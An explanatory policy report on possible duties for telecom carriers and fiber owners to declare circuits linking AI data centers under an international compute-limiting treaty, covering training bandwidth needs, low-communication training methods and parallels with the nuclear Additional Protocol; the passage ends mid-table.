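# Declaration duties for telecom operators under an international AI compute agreement

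## What would carriers declare, and why would an AI agreement ask?

A compute agreement is a treaty that limits the computing power used for artificial intelligence, whether at one site, in one training run or in total. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together, often for months, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. Plans for policing such a treaty therefore start with the buildings and the chips inside. A declaration duty for telecom operators would extend the checks to the lines between the buildings. Companies that sell or own long-distance fiber would tell an office in their own country, the national authority, which high-capacity circuits end at AI data centers. That office would file the list with the treaty body, the international organization that checks it. The idea borrows from the Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997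 model text, under which states tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about far more of their nuclear industry than the nuclear material itself. No treaty puts such a duty on telecom operators today, and no published proposal for an AI treaty appears to either.

Suppose an agreement allows up to 10,000 AI chips at any one site. A company builds two sites with 9,000 chips each, leases fiber between them and trains one model on all 18,000. Both sites pass inspection with correct chip counts, but the company has trained the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent, and counting chips would not reveal it.

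*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a smaller version of the problem. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race toward AI that outperforms humans at every mental task. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training. It leaves groups of chips unmonitored up to the combined power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of measure. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, assuming they run in a fast low-precision mode at half of peak speed. If groups of this size were linked without any loss of efficiency, ten would need 73 days and a hundred would need about a week.

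Real links lose efficiency, and the capacity needed depends heavily on the training method. But the arithmetic explains the draft's definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together on a job. The same 160 chips can fall inside or outside the treaty depending on whether a cable connects them, so someone has to know about the cable.

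How much links between sites matter depends on what the agreement caps. A per-site cap is the most vulnerable, because linked sites can work together as one larger site while each stays under the cap. A cap on the operations in one training run still applies to a run that spans two sites, but an inspector at either site sees only part of the work and may mistake it for a smaller, legal run. If the cap covers all the chips in a country, links hardly matter, because neither splitting chips across sites nor linking them changes the total.

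### From one chip hall to another

Inside a chip hall, short cables and switches connect the chips at very high speed. Traffic for another site leaves this network through a router at its edge. A transponder then converts the data into light of one exact wavelength, and a multiplexer combines many wavelengths on a single optical fiber. The fiber leaves the building through the fiber entrance, where ducts bring in cables from outside. The building's wiring usually meets the carrier's in a nearby room, where the carrier's responsibility begins.

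Beyond that point the cable typically follows a road, a railway or a pipeline, with amplifiers in small huts every 80 to 100 kilometers to boost the light as it weakens. It may pass through several of the carrier's own buildings, where technicians patch one cable to the next. The far site has the same equipment in reverse order. A link normally uses a pair of strands, one for each direction of data.

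In a declaration, a circuit means a dedicated transmission path between two named end points. It can be a single leased wavelength or a whole fiber pair. Ordinary internet service doesn't count as a circuit, because many customers' traffic shares the same equipment and there is no fixed far end to report.

A carrier sells transmission to others. The fiber owner owns the physical strands and may be the carrier, an electric utility, a railway, a state or a cloud company. Large customers often rent only the strands and install their own transponders at the ends. The trade calls this dark fiber, a term that also covers strands not yet in use. Some customers buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right, often for about twenty years, to use fiber or capacity that someone else still owns. Lit capacity is the data rate that the equipment now installed on a fiber can carry. It can rise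 many times over when the user replaces the equipment at the ends, without new digging or a new contract.

These arrangements determine who could declare what.

| Arrangement | Who runs the transmission equipment | Who knows the end points | Who knows the lit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased wavelength | Carrier | Carrier and customer | Carrier and customer |
| Dark fiber, leased or under an IRU | Customer | Fiber owner and customer | Customer |
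| Customer's own fiber | Customer | Customer | Customer |

For a leased wavelength, a carrier could declare nearly everything of interest: both addresses, the data rate, the customer's name and the date the service began. For dark fiber, the owner could give the addresses, the route and the number of strands, but would have to guess the data rate. If the customer owns the fiber, no carrier has anything to declare.

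Even the column on end points slightly overstates what carriers know. A long route often consists of segments from several owners. One company may supply the strands from the first data center to a city halfway, and another the strands for the rest. Each knows where its own segment ends, but neither needs to know that the full route connects two chip halls. A useful declaration would have to let the national authority work out the full route from its segments.

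### Microsoft's linked sites

Linking distant AI data centers is already ordinary commercial practice. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta to form what it calls an AI superfactory. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites about 700 miles and five states apart and describes a design for training and running models across connected locations. Microsoft's motive was unrelated to treaties. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and floor space of any single facility.

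The fiber belongs to the AI WAN (wide area network), a dedicated network that Microsoft uses to connect its AI sites. Microsoft gives the network's size as 120,000 miles, but the industry counts fiber by the strand, so one mile of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 fiber miles. If the whole total lay along a single 700-mile route, it would come to about 170 strands. The network is nationwide, so the Wisconsin–Atlanta route could have far fewer. Neither that route's strand count nor its lit capacity can be worked out from total mileage. A treaty body that received only such totals could tell that a company was building a big network, but not which sites could train together.

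The company's two accounts also differ on where the fiber came from. *Infinite scale* describes more than 120,000 new fiber miles delivered across the United States in a year. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, some of the cables are new, while the company acquired others years ago and has now repurposed them. The second account is harder for a declaration duty to handle, because a rule that covered only new orders would miss fiber bought long ago for ordinary cloud traffic and moved this year to AI training. The duty would also have to cover existing stock and changes of use.

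The duty to declare would also have to apply to Microsoft itself. Cloud companies often own their long-distance fiber or control it under long-term rights of use (IRUs), and in many countries a company that carries only its own traffic doesn't need a carrier's license. A duty written for licensed carriers would cover the wavelengths that a smaller AI company rents, but it could miss much of the fiber between the world's largest training sites. The agreement would therefore need to name fiber owners and IRU holders alongside carriers, whatever their status under telecom law.

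A declared link would be weak evidence of what the sites were doing. Microsoft says the network is meant to connect different generations of supercomputers and give AI developers access to more of its data centers. Some of its traffic may serve a single training run spread over two states, and some may be copied data sets or finished models being sent to users. A circuit shows that joint training is possible, but inspectors would have to look at the sites to learn whether it happened.

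### What the existing designs ask for

No binding agreement capping AI computing power is in force. Scher and colleagues judged that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not yet exist as of mid-2025, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

The draft treaty is nonetheless specific about declarations. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would move every covered cluster into facilities declared to the treaty's technical body. It would also file a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, along with their "associated interconnects". It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. States would also report any training run above 10^22 operations before it began.

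The draft's closest reference to fiber is the phrase "associated interconnects", which it does not define. The phrase normally suggests the cables and switches that join chips within a hall, but it could also include a circuit to another state. The draft's definition of a cluster supports the broader reading, since it groups chips by the bandwidth between them as well as by location. On either reading, the state would most naturally get the information from the chips' operator, who has the most to gain from omitting a link. None of the draft's fifteen articles puts a duty on carriers or fiber owners.

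Other parts of the draft mention networks. Inspectors could measure network traffic at declared sites, and the technical body could limit the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the data center's own network, so that a site can run existing models but not train new ones. The draft also restricts research into distributed training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. An appendix on finding hidden chips lists people and records that authorities could consult: chip makers, server vendors, electricity data, construction staff, and the technicians who install the cooling. The appendix does not mention telecom companies, though they would fit easily on that list. The whistleblower article protects suppliers, which would presumably include a carrier's engineer who reported a concealed link.

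*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organizations such as major AI companies and cloud providers that own or use thousands of high-end AI chips would declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were accurate and complete. Chips spread over many locations would count as one cluster if a single entity controlled them.

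Baker and colleagues' definition uses a test of control, whereas the MIRI draft uses a test of bandwidth, and the choice affects whether anyone needs circuit data. The treaty body can apply a test of control mainly by knowing who owns and operates each site, but for a test of bandwidth it needs to know which sites are connected. Two companies that each run one site and pool them for a single training run might pass the test of control, but they would fail the test of bandwidth if somebody reported the link. An agreement that adopted Baker and colleagues' definition unchanged would have less use for carriers' reports and would probably miss more arrangements of this kind.

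Baker and colleagues also list fifteen supplementary methods, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to verify compliance on their own. One is information from data center suppliers, in public statements or privately disclosed documents. Carriers supply data centers, so their circuit records would fall under this method and would also be supplementary evidence.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to giving the technical reason for declaring circuits. They propose dividing a data center into small pods, perhaps on the order of a hundred chips each, and allowing only slow connections between them. In one common way of splitting up training, each pod works on its own share of the data, and the pods must then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model, which take up about as much space as the model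 itself. Answering users' questions requires sending only the input and output text, so a slow connection permits it but severely slows training across pods. The same reasoning applies to links between buildings, since a very fast circuit would let two AI sites share training in a way that a slow one would not. But the checks that Scher and Thiergart describe to prevent tampering with the approved slow cables are random inspections and cameras in data centers, along with monitoring of the supply chain for interconnect equipment.

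A more recent conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes monitoring the uplink that connects a data center's clusters to the outside world. All traffic to a second site has to pass through that uplink, so a device there would gather raw evidence of what the computers were doing. If such devices worked and every AI facility had one, they would reveal much more than a carrier's statement that a circuit exists. A carrier could still add a report from outside the site. It has no stake in the training run, and its report would name the building at the other end of the circuit, which may be one that nobody has declared.

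### Why chips come first

These designs all start with computing hardware because chips are the scarce input and their supply chain is narrow enough for a treaty body to monitor. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory they need, and that the whole chain depends on lithography machines built by a single Dutch company, ASML. Locating the chips is also the first step toward everything else, since with present technology inspectors need physical access to a chip before they can be confident about how its owner uses it.

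Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering what else one could count. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on much activity unrelated to AI. Algorithms and data are easy to hide because they take up so little space. AI chips are specialized and bulky, so accounting for them is the least intrusive option.

Fiber does badly on this test. Like electricity, it serves everyone, and the same cable may carry a bank's backups and a television network's feeds alongside the traffic of a training run. It has many owners of different kinds. A strand's capacity depends on the equipment at its ends, so counting strands says very little about capacity. Above all, a circuit matters to the agreement only if there are AI chips at the end of it, and the treaty body can know that only from a register of chips. Circuit declarations make sense as a second layer,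 once the chip register has established which addresses to ask about.

The first layer is weaker for small clusters, though, because they are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They rate satellite images as very useful at the two largest sizes, somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and no help at 100. Under their timetable, authorities would register the biggest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 chips by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest over two years. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so some chips would be missing from the records from the start. A state or company that wanted to cheat would therefore have good reason to build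 many small sites and connect them.

Baker and colleagues also note that the growing success of decentralized training makes inspections for hidden clusters less dependable. They propose relying on whistleblowers and on tracking each chip from the factory onward, which could work however small the individual sites are. This is a reasonable answer for chips made after tracking begins, but a weaker one for chips that already exist. A record of connections might help inspectors find those existing chips when a record of chips cannot.

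How useful carrier declarations are as leads depends partly on how the duty is worded. If it covers circuits that end at declared AI facilities, it will expose a hidden site only when someone connects that site to a declared one. A carrier linking two hidden sites to each other would have nothing to report. A duty to declare every fast circuit to any building would close that gap, but it would also cover thousands of hospitals, banks and universities. The usefulness of declarations also depends on how much data two sites must exchange to train one model, because a carrier can flag a link only if it stands out from ordinary business traffic.

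## How much capacity between sites does AI training need?

Depending on the training method, two sites that train one model together may need a few gigabits per second between them, or thousands of terabits per second. A link at the low end looks like an ordinary business line, while one at the high end would have thirty times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. A duty to declare "high-capacity" circuits needs a threshold somewhere in that range.

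At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which contains one correction for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). In data parallelism, the sites split the data between them and each keeps a full copy of the model. In synchronous training, the sites combine their gradients after every step and all wait for this to finish before starting the next.

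Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters is trained at two sites. If each correction takes 2 bytes, one exchange comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, in each direction. The required link speed depends on how long a step lasts. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives 10 seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude. At that pace, the two sites need 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) each way.

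That figure assumes that the transfer runs while the chips compute. If the transfer instead started after the computation and had to finish in half a second, it would need 32 Tbit/s. One pair of fiber strands can carry either rate. Standard equipment puts 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) on a pair, for a total of 51.2 Tbit/s. The slower transfer would use two of these channels, and the faster one would use 40.

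Companies can also divide the model itself, with the first layers at one site and the rest at another. *PowerScale* (2026) gives Microsoft's AI superfactory as an example. The link then carries the intermediate result for each token (a word or part of a word), so the traffic depends on the amount of text in a batch. Suppose each token's result consists of 16,000 values of 2 bytes and a batch has 63 million tokens, the largest that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its v3 model. One step then sends 16 terabits forward and about as much back, the same as in the first example. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the result suggests that a large synchronous run stays in the terabit range even when the model is divided.

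### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far larger case. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined whether companies could keep building bigger models if no single location had enough electricity. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center beside each one, all connected by a 4,800 km fiber ring. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, enough to train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days.

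Each step in this run takes about 5 seconds and ends with an exchange of roughly 1.15 petabits (1 petabit is 1,000 terabits). Epoch chose to let exchanges lengthen the training by at most 5 percent, which leaves 250 milliseconds for each one. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the data takes another 190 milliseconds if neighboring sites have 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s) between them in both directions.

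With 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s on each fiber pair, 6 Pbit/s requires about 120 pairs. These 240 strands would fit in one industry-standard 288-strand cable. Epoch estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding chips.

The network would cost more than Epoch estimates, because Epoch's list of assumptions doesn't include transponders. The design would need about 350,000 of them, two for every channel on every fiber pair across all 23 links. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion, or about 4 percent of construction costs. Anyone who could afford the rest of the project could still afford the network.

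The fiber count also depends heavily on whether engineers schedule computing and transmission to take turns or overlap. In Epoch's design they take turns, and the links are busy for about 0.2 seconds out of every 5. Spreading the transfer over the whole step would reduce the required capacity to 230 Tbit/s, which five fiber pairs could carry instead of 120. A synchronous run can't spread it fully, because the last corrections become available only at the end of the step, but Epoch notes that computing and transmission can partly overlap.

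*Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026), citing another source, reports that bandwidth between training clusters may reach petabytes per second. One petabyte per second is 8 Pbit/s. The paper adds that companies usually build less capacity between sites than within them.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the difference between its current parameters and those it had at the last exchange. The sites average these differences, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Exchanging once every H steps instead of after every step reduces traffic by a factor of H.

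If sites training the model with 1 trillion parameters exchange data every 100 steps, they send 16 terabits every 1,000 seconds, which requires 16 Gbit/s. If they also round each value to 4 bits instead of 16, they need 4 Gbit/s. That is 1/400 of the capacity for synchronous training and well below the 25 Gbit/s in the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster. The draft would still cover such a run, but only because its definition also includes chips networked to work together.

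Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) develops the method further. It aims mainly to keep a training run going when hardware fails, and it inherits the low traffic of the earlier method. The model is divided into 24 fragments of similar size. Each site, which Google calls a learner, trains without stopping to wait and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, usually one, and then allows a short grace period for others. It collects the fragment from the learners that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, updates the fragment and sends it back. If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out and the rest carry on.

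Each fragment goes through this cycle once every 24 steps, so the links carry only about one twenty-fourth of the model at each step. With 10-second steps, training a 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 67 Gbit/s, or 17 Gbit/s with 4-bit values.

Google tested the method on much smaller models. It trained conventional ones with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The 9-billion-parameter model scored an average of 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for one trained with ordinary data parallelism. On image benchmarks it scored slightly lower, 55.3 against 56.2.

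Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners spread across four US regions. Training ran about as fast as the same method did inside one data center, and more than ten times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same distances. Google calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a large run and nobody had done so for this test.

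The bandwidth figures come from a simulation of the 5-billion-parameter model. They are the capacities, in Gbit/s, at which the chips spend 95 percent of their time computing and 5 percent waiting for data.

| Sites | Step time | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit values | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
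| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Decoupled DiLoCo needs about 60 times less capacity than ordinary data parallelism, and about 230 times less with 4-bit values. In the ring that the simulation assumes, n sites need 2(n − 1)/n times the capacity that two sites need. Eight sites therefore need 75 percent more than two, and the requirement stays below twice the two-site level however many sites join.

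Compression has limits, though. In a separate test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit values increased the model's error by 0.09 percent, while 2-bit values increased it by 32 percent. Results at 12 billion parameters also don't prove that the method works equally well at a trillion.

### Distance and delay

Delay, as well as capacity, constrains synchronous training. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through standard fiber, and adding capacity does not reduce that time. In *ScaleAcross*, Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) describe the data exchanges in modern distributed training as highly sensitive to both delay and bandwidth.

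In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated synchronous training on up to 8,192 chips split between two sites. When the sites were less than 10 km apart, the chips hardly ever waited for data. The authors consider 10 to 100 km the best range for separate sites. At 1,000 km, training a model with 175 billion parameters on Nvidia H100 chips took about 26 times as long as with the sites side by side. On the older, slower A100, it took only about 4 times as long, because the chips spent more time computing and the delay mattered less. Doubling the link's capacity made almost no difference. All four authors work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and their paper recommends a new hollow-core type that carries signals faster.

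A factor of 26 seems inconsistent with Epoch's ring, which is almost five times as long but slows training by at most 5 percent. The results differ because the sites in the Corning simulation wait more often. They exchange corrections separately for each layer of the model, so a model with 96 layers can incur a 5-millisecond delay 96 times per step, or about half a second in total. Epoch's sites exchange all their corrections together and incur the delay once. Epoch AI also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are slightly farther apart.

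The Corning results don't justify limiting the declaration duty to short links. They show that synchronous training is easiest within about 100 km and needs careful engineering beyond that. Distance hardly matters for low-communication training, because a few milliseconds of delay are negligible when sites exchange data every 15 minutes.

### Four possible triggers

There appears to be no public count of the circuits that end at AI data centers, so we can only reason about how many ordinary cloud links each rule would cover. Limiting the duty to circuits that end at AI facilities excludes most of the world's business lines. But AI halls often share a campus with ordinary cloud servers, so every link that serves the campus might qualify.

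Lit capacity is the most direct trigger for a declaration. For each capacity threshold, the following table gives the number of parameters in the smallest model whose training would exceed it. The figures are for two sites, 10-second steps and transfers that run continuously in the background.

| Threshold | Exchange at every step, 16-bit values | Exchange every 24 steps, 16-bit values | Exchange every 24 steps, 4-bit values |
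|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tbit/s | 625 billion | 15 trillion | 60 trillion |
| 100 Gbit/s | 63 billion | 1.5 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 10 Gbit/s | 6 billion | 150 billion | 600 billion |

A threshold of 1 Tbit/s would cover little beyond synchronous training of very large models and the main links between big cloud regions, which only a few companies have. At 100 Gbit/s, the rule would cover synchronous training of most models that matter to a treaty, and probably most links between cloud data centers, since carriers sell 100 Gbit/s as a standard product. At 10 Gbit/s, it would cover nearly every data center link.

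Whatever the threshold, it would have to apply to the combined capacity of all circuits between the same two facilities. Carriers sell capacity one wavelength at a time, so if each were counted separately, a customer could lease ten wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s without reaching a threshold of 1 Tbit/s. Dark fiber is harder to cover because its owner can only guess how much capacity is lit.

Counting fiber pairs avoids this difficulty. The owner knows how many pairs it has leased, and faster equipment doesn't change the count. But one pair could carry more than thirty times the traffic of a trillion-parameter model's synchronous exchanges, so a threshold of ten pairs would miss that run. It would catch Epoch's 10-gigawatt run as designed, but perhaps not the same run with better scheduling. Cloud companies buy pairs in bulk to allow for growth, so the threshold would also cover routes that carry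 only ordinary traffic or none. A threshold of one pair would reveal far more sites that could train together, but it would still miss every leased wavelength.

Measuring total capacity per facility would identify a site that has modest links to many partners. It could be quite informative for a facility that only answers users' text questions, because that work needs very little bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware produces around 10,000 tokens per second per chip or less, and allow 2 bytes per token. At that rate, 100,000 chips would send out about 16 Gbit/s. Pictures and video take more, but several terabits per second of dedicated capacity at a facility of this kind would call for an explanation.

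A rule based on a facility's total capacity would cover most large cloud campuses, because on a mixed campus the total wouldn't separate AI training from backups, storage and other customers' traffic. No single carrier knows a facility's total, so the national authority would have to compile it from all the carriers' reports. The total also wouldn't show where the links go, which is what inspectors most need to know.

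The widest rule would cover any dedicated circuit that ends at an AI facility, whatever the circuit's capacity. It would reveal both synchronous and low-communication training if the sites use a dedicated circuit. It would also cover every ordinary cloud link at those facilities, including backup routes that may stand idle for years.

That burden is manageable. A country with 200 AI facilities and 20 circuits at each would have 4,000 entries to report, which a modest database can handle. Wavelengths usually have a capacity of 10 Gbit/s or more, so the definition of a circuit already excludes the many small lines for alarms, telephones and building controls. A training run that needs only 4 Gbit/s would still show up in the declarations if its operator leased a 10 Gbit/s wavelength for it.

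This last rule seems the best of the four. Carriers have nothing to calculate, and nobody can get around it by dividing one large link into several smaller ones. Carriers could not leave out a circuit because of its capacity, and "high-capacity" would only describe the circuits that the treaty body examines first. It might, for instance, start with any two AI facilities with more than 1 Tbit/s between them, and with dark fiber, whose capacity could rise to that level without notice.

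### Runs that would not stand out

Low-communication training could make any such list less useful. If training a trillion-parameter model takes only 4 to 17 Gbit/s between sites, its traffic is no larger than that of a busy chatbot service, and the circuit that carries it looks like thousands of others. The sites could even use ordinary internet service instead of a dedicated circuit, and the carrier would then have nothing to declare.

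The requirement is still falling. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a variant of DiLoCo that adjusts the time between exchanges as training proceeds. In the paper's main experiment, the variant needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo needed 100, and produced a slightly better model. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't limit the size of such runs anytime soon. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that monitoring internet traffic and capping the bandwidth of AI sites would probably not stop a determined developer.

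Low-communication training tends to make the model worse, and the harm grows as the sites exchange data less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so their average becomes a poorer guide to how the model should change. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Adding sites also hurts. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) says the central difficulty with DiLoCo is that more copies produce a worse model when the amount of training data stays the same. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

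Google's results are more encouraging for the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* finds almost no loss of quality with eight learners and argues that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But Google's learners exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, not every 1,000. The two findings are compatible if long gaps between exchanges harm quality much more than short ones, although nobody has shown how long the gaps can be before quality suffers in a model with a trillion parameters. If that is right, a developer who cares about quality has a reason to pay for more capacity and is more likely to lease a circuit that a carrier would report.

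Epoch also argues that the largest AI companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford efficient data centers joined by their own fiber, and that governments can easily track sites on a dedicated fiber network. As of December 2025, the biggest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the leading models. The computing power used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, but Epoch doubted that it would catch up this decade.

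This argument is weaker under a treaty than it is today. Epoch asked what companies would choose if they could build freely. A company barred from exceeding a cap at one site can't legally choose the efficient option, and it might accept using 50 percent more computing power to get around the rule. The argument is therefore strongest for the largest runs, where 50 percent more means billions of dollars in extra chips, and for companies that want to finish before their rivals. Those are also the runs of most concern under a compute agreement. For smaller violations, inspectors should not take a declaration showing no fast circuit between two sites as assurance that the sites are training separately.

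## What does the nuclear Additional Protocol require, and does it fit fiber?

Countries without nuclear weapons that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which works like an accounting system. The state divides its nuclear plants into areas, records each batch of uranium or plutonium that enters or leaves an area, and reports the totals. Inspectors then measure the stock. Any difference between the records and the measurement is called "material unaccounted for", and a large difference needs an explanation.

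Accounts of this kind can reveal that plutonium is missing from a declared plant, but they do little to expose a plant the state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a research center that the IAEA inspected regularly. According to *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), the undetected Iraqi facilities were a large part of the reason the traditional agreement came to seem inadequate.

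A dispute with North Korea showed that the IAEA also needed milder ways to ask about places that a state had left out of its declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of separated plutonium, but the IAEA's laboratory results suggested that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that might hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA had the legal right to make the request, but using that right set off an international crisis.

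In December 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began a review called Programme 93+2. Mayhew (2022) recounts what followed in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. By June 1995 the agency had separated the measures it could take under its existing powers from those that needed new legal authority. A committee of member states, known as Committee 24, began negotiating the new powers in 1996. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the resulting model text on 15 May 1997.

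The committee needed a list of equipment that states would report exporting and a list of manufacturing activities. For exports, it avoided negotiating a new list by adopting one that the IAEA already used in a voluntary reporting scheme and that came from a group of nuclear supplier countries. The manufacturing list took more thought. Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, told the committee that the aim had been to identify every known process for obtaining nuclear material, along with the signs that such a process exists. Some signs are necessary and sufficient for the process, and others only suggest it. He put beryllium metal in the second group because other materials can achieve the same effects. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced weapons, was stronger evidence because its existence implies nuclear material somewhere. The committee still left tritium out because including it would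 have broken the consensus.

### What a state reports

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the model text of the Additional Protocol. Article 2 lists what a state reports, and Article 3 sets the dates for reporting it. Most items concern the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to disposing of waste. The cycle's most sensitive stages are enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

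| Article | What the state reports | Strength of the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorizes, controls or commissions | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(ii) | Operating details of nuclear plants that the IAEA requests and the state agrees to supply | Must report once agreed | As agreed |
| 2.a.(iii) | Every building on each nuclear site, with a map | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
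| 2.a.(iv) | The scale of each manufacturing activity listed in Annex I | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(vi) | Large stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel, and trade in them for non-nuclear uses | Must report | Stocks: 180 days, then yearly; trade: yearly |
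| 2.a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from ordinary safeguards | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(viii) | Certain waste that contains plutonium or other weapons-usable material | Must report | 180 days before further processing; changes of location yearly |
| 2.a.(ix) | Exports of the equipment and materials in Annex II, and confirmation of imports if the IAEA asks | Must report | Exports: quarterly; imports: 60 days after a request |
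| 2.a.(x) | Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Must report | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.b.(i) | Other research, mainly private, on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | "Every reasonable effort" | 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.b.(ii) | What happens at a place outside a site that the IAEA thinks may be connected with it | "Every reasonable effort", on request | In a timely fashion |
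| 2.c | Clarification of anything already reported | Must answer, on request | None fixed |

The 180 days start when the protocol enters into force. Yearly updates cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 May, while export reports are due 60 days after the end of each quarter. A state with no changes still has to file a report saying so.

Most of these duties are unconditional, and they cover private companies as well as government bodies. A state can't leave a centrifuge factory out of its declaration just because the factory is privately owned, though it will usually need a domestic law that makes the owner report. The softer standard applies where a government may not have the facts. In its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the IAEA explains that states need not supply information they can't obtain, but they must try to obtain it.

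The same distinction would work for circuits. A state party could have an unconditional duty to report the end points and data rates of leased wavelengths, because carriers know them. The owner of dark fiber can only guess how much capacity a customer has lit, so "every reasonable effort" would be the realistic standard there, unless the customer also had a duty to report.

The protocol's timetable fits fiber less well. A factory that opens on 1 January need not appear in a declaration until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. The IAEA can tolerate that delay because centrifuge plants take years to build, but the largest training run that Epoch AI modeled takes about 100 days. Even with quarterly declarations, two sites could lease a circuit in January, finish training in April and cancel the lease before the first declaration was due at the end of May. The declaration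 would still help an investigation, but it would come too late to stop the run. The article on waste is a better model because it requires notice before the activity starts.

### A centrifuge workshop on paper

The guidelines contain sample declarations from an imaginary country called Ruritania. One covers the first activity on Annex I, the manufacture of rotor tubes for gas centrifuges. These are the thin-walled cylinders that spin uranium gas to enrich it. In condensed form, the entry looks like this:

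| Entry | Reference | Annex I item | Location | Scale of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
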